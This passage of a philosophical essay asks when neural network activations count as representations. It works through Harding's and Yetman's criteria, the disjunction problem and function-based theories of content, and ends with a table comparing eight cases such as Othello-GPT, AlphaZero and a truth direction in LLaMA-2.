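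These examples show that a correct representation neither guarantees success nor is required for it. But Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, and a map that is wrong about most of Toronto clearly meets it. She also says only that misrepresentation typically makes performance worse. Yetman's better counterexample is knowledge, a representational state that can't be false. A defender of Harding could reply that the same state would have been a false belief if the facts had been different.

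Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether activations represent a property only relative to a particular task, as Harding holds. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any two other places in the city. The difference matters for Othello-GPT, which uses its internal board to predict moves but seems to rely on something else when it learns a new task from a few examples. Harding can say that it represents the board for the first task and not the second, while Yetman would have to decide whether its board-related behaviour is robust enough overall. Harding's claims are closer to what a single experiment can establish, but Yetman's are more informative when true because they predict what the network will do on untried tasks.

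### A horse in bad light

Neither account settles what a state stands for. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text, and Harding starts from a property the researcher has already chosen. As in the earlier example, a horse in bad light might trigger a "dog" state, this time in an image classifier. If the state means whatever causes it, the classifier has made no error, so a theory of content has to explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or horse in bad light".

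Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. A probe can't solve it, because the researcher chooses the labels. A probe trained to detect "dog or horse in bad light" would score slightly higher than one trained to detect dogs, since horses in bad light would no longer count as errors.

One response is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light, which excludes the horse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes several difficulties with this. Even in good light, a dog affects an animal's brain only through an image on the retina, and a classifier only through pixel values, so the state could mean the image or the pixels. It could also mean "dog in good light". And if it means "dog" in good light, we still need a reason to think it means the same in the dark. Fodor's own solution relies on a one-way dependence.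 Horses trigger the state only because dogs do, so if dogs stopped triggering it, horses would too, but dogs would still trigger it if horses didn't. According to the encyclopedia, no proposed solution has won general agreement.

Other philosophers appeal to what a state is for. In *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, Müller (2007) borrows Peter Wallis's example of a rock hanging from a tree. The rock expands in the heat, so it carries information about temperature, as a thermometer does. But only the thermometer can be wrong, because people made it to show the temperature.

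Nobody designed the states of an animal's brain, so teleological theories base the functions of those states on a history of selection. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, even if disease stops it from doing so, because past selection favoured secreting melatonin. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of this approach, distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the distinction to monkeys' warning calls. The monkey that calls is the producer, the monkeys that respond are the consumers, and the call means that the circumstances are ones in which their response would help them survive.

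In the classifier, the early layers produce the "dog" state and the later layers consume it by giving the answer "dog". This answer serves its purpose only if the photograph shows a dog, so on Millikan's approach the state means "dog" and is false because the photograph shows a horse. But Harding notes that function theorists who follow Karen Neander usually don't count a case as misrepresentation when the mechanism works normally and only the environment is unfavorable. The early layers worked normally that evening, so on this view the state may not have been a misrepresentation.

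Nicholas Shea's theory, varitel semantics, is the easiest to apply to networks because it explicitly allows functions to come from learning. As Harding summarizes it, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information that helps explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilized. Training looks like this kind of stabilization, since it keeps weight changes because they reduce error, much as natural selection kept hearts because they pump blood. In one respect the theory is easier to apply to networks than to animals, because a network's designers write down its objective.

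It is often unclear which objective counts. Developers train a language model first to predict text and then, with a different objective, to be useful. The model may then learn a new task from examples in a prompt, without any change to its weights, and Harding considers it unclear whether this can create a function. She avoids the problem by stipulating the task. Penguins raise a similar question, because their flippers descend from wings. On one version of the selection theory, only recent selection counts, so flippers no longer have the function of flight. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning a network could give its existing states new functions.

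*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Explanations that appeal to learning assume that the system is already organized to use some of its states as indicators of other things, so they can't explain how it first came to represent anything. This is a fair criticism of learning-based theories as accounts of where representation comes from, but it matters less when we are asking what a state means in a network whose later layers already use it.

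A larger problem for the eight cases is that a function doesn't always determine the content. For example, the seedling network's function of naming species doesn't determine whether the content is distance from the trunk or the street-grid total. Similarly, if a language model's only function is to predict text, its states may represent only text. Harding reports Mollo and Millière's suggestion that later training gives models tasks that involve the world. So on a function-based theory, whether a model represents Canberra could depend on the stage of training.

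### Whole networks as scientific models

For Harding and Yetman, the user of a representation is the rest of the network, but when scientists call a whole network a model of some target, the scientists are the users. This is Duede's distinction between functional and relational representation. Because he regards networks as highly idealized models, he warns against treating their activations as a description of how the target works.

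One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the energy change when a material forms from its elements. The researchers who trained it found that its first layer grouped elements roughly as the periodic table does, while later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. They concluded that it had learned "essential domain knowledge". Duede objects that they assume what they should prove, since layers that transform information need not be combining chemical concepts. He makes a similar point about heat maps that show which parts of a picture affect a classifier's answer. A map that highlights an eagle's beak and white head suggests that the network has learned what eagles look like, but networks often rely on irrelevant cues, such as the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photography.

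This caution is justified for networks that nobody has tested by intervention. It applies less to Othello-GPT, because researchers have tested its internal board by editing it. Duede's claim is about what we can assume in general, so one exception doesn't refute it. His standard for a detailed model also requires an interpretation for a large proportion of the units and weights, which nobody has given even for Othello-GPT.

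Kieval is more sceptical than Duede. His 2025 chapter, *Representation learning without representationalism*, is subtitled "a non-representational account of deep learning models in scientific practice". In his 2026 paper for the Philosophy of Science Association, he accepts that some networks represent their targets, and distinguishes two families of accounts of representation. Substantive accounts require a real relation between model and target, such as similarity, or parts of the model that denote parts of the target. Deflationary accounts require only the right practices for justifying inferences from model to target.

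Kieval argues that a generic network fails the substantive accounts because scientists have no agreed way to interpret its parts. It also fails a leading deflationary account, which requires scientists to give the elements of a model an empirical meaning. Without this requirement, any inference from one thing to another could count as representation, but Kieval thinks the concept would then risk becoming trivial. Ramsey made much the same complaint about connectionism.

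Kieval's solution is to look at how scientists design the network. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has a built-in constraint that the distances it estimates between amino acids must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance by way of a third. Distances in real molecules obey this too, so the constraint gives scientists some reason to think that what the network learns holds for proteins, even if they can't interpret its activations. Kieval calls this indirect characterization.

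In the planetary orbit case, the network that received positions as 7,000 unrelated bins had a generic design that reflected almost nothing about planets. Newton's mechanics motivated the design of the network that Liu and colleagues limited to two past positions. By Kieval's standard, this second network has a better claim to represent the solar system, even though a longer context gives better predictions.

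### The cases side by side

The table lists one candidate representation from each of the eight cases, except for Go and its relatives, which have two. Programmers supplied AlphaGo with liberties, while AlphaZero learned chess concepts from play, so each has its own entry. The last column compares the engineering use, Harding's three criteria and Yetman's four conditions, all of which apply to internal states.

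| Candidate | What people chose | What was learned | Decodable? | Used? | Is error defined? | Called a representation by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts in OLMo | Training text | Vectors from which a linear formula gives the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the facts | All three |
| Liberties in AlphaGo's input | Input planes and the code that fills them | What to do with the counts | Yes | Probably, since they improved play | Yes, by the rules of Go | All three, if the input code is part of the system |
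| Chess concepts in AlphaZero | Rules, network design, concepts to probe for | Activations that track many of the concepts | Often | Not tested by editing | Yes, by each concept's definition | Engineering use; others undecided |
| Letter counts in small language models | Tokens | A count at the word's last token | Yes | Often not | Yes, by the spelling | Engineering use |
| Force in the orbit network | Position bins, training to predict the next position | An approximate record of the force | Yes | Not tested for predicting orbits | Yes, by Newton's law | Engineering use; others undecided |
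| Ownership of discs in Othello-GPT | Lists of moves | A "mine" or "yours" code for each square | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the rules of Othello | All three |
| Truth direction in the largest LLaMA-2 | Training text, labelled sentences for the probe | A direction common to several topics | Yes, for simple statements | Yes, for labelling sentences | Only if the content is truth and not common belief | Engineering use; three criteria, for labelling |
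| "John" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B | Network design, neurons as the parts to study | A neuron that promotes the word "John" | Not measured with a probe | Yes | Unclear | Engineering use; others doubtful |
| Neighbours shared by vision and language models | Image-caption pairs, similarity measure | Similar groupings of inputs | No property specified | Not tested | No | Engineering use |

The commercial face classifiers from the first case are missing because nobody outside the companies could examine their activations. These three accounts also don't apply to a group's share of a data set, because that share is not an internal state.

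The standards of error in the table all come from outside the network. Wu's stricter account requires the system's own organization to treat a false state as a failure. The closest of the eight cases is the truth signal that helped predict whether a model would retract its answer, but a correlation with retraction is far from enough to meet this requirement.

Some of the disagreements in the last column are about the word "representation". A simple test is whether people would still disagree if they had the results of every possible experiment. The blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?* describes a dispute that would continue. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reserve "genuine" representation for states with the properties of language, such as reference and truth, even if function-based theories can explain simpler states. The post calls the dispute at that point "merely verbal".

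The disagreement about letter counts is mostly of this kind. Everyone can accept that a probe reads the right count and that the model often answers wrongly anyway. An engineer will call the count a representation, and Harding will deny that it is one for this task. Failing Yetman's conditions doesn't settle the question, because they are meant to be sufficient and may not be necessary. Facts would matter again if researchers found that the model uses the count for something else.

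Duede and Kieval also agree on most of the facts about the orbit network. Both accept that its outputs stand for positions of planets and that scientists can't in general match its parts to parts of the solar system. On this basis, Duede calls the whole network a representation, while Kieval says only that it produces representations, namely its predictions. The difference in wording matters in practice because, under Kieval's usage, scientists should ask what justified the design before they trust the model in new conditions.

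The "John" neuron raises the question of whether instructions count as representations. Yetman considers only states that are supposed to fit the world, like beliefs, and sets aside directive states, which the world is supposed to fit, like desires. A neuron that promotes a word looks more like an instruction than a description. Ward holds that a directive state is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. The neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, so it may be too closely tied to one effect to qualify. Whether instructions count is largely a matter of definition, but experiments could test whether later layers ever use this one for anything except producing "John".

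The open questions about AlphaZero's chess concepts and the orbit network's force are empirical. If somebody edited the activations that encode the force and the predicted path changed to match, Harding and Yetman would both have much more reason to say that the network represents force. A similar experiment on chess concepts is harder because Harding requires the edit to leave other properties unchanged. It is harder still to judge whether the neighbours shared by vision and language models count as representation, because nobody has yet specified what the pattern is about. Wu's term "statistical encoding", for a state that compresses regularities in data, describes what researchers have found there without assuming that it is a representation.

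AlphaGo's liberties are the easiest case because their meaning is derived, like a stop sign's. Programmers decided what each plane would stand for, so a bug that miscounted liberties would be an error, and there is no disjunction problem. Nobody assigned a meaning to Othello-GPT's directions, so their content has to come from what the network does with them.

The truth direction involves both kinds of disagreement and a third. Experiments could show whether the signal follows the facts or popular opinion, and whether the model uses it for more than labelling sentences, which bears on whether it meets Yetman's conditions. If the signal follows popular opinion, it might be a representation of truth that wrongly marks "Sydney is Australia's capital" as true, or a correct representation of what people believe. This is the disjunction problem again, with a popular mistake in place of the horse.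 Even if we knew what the signal responds to, we would still need a theory of content to say whether it is wrong.
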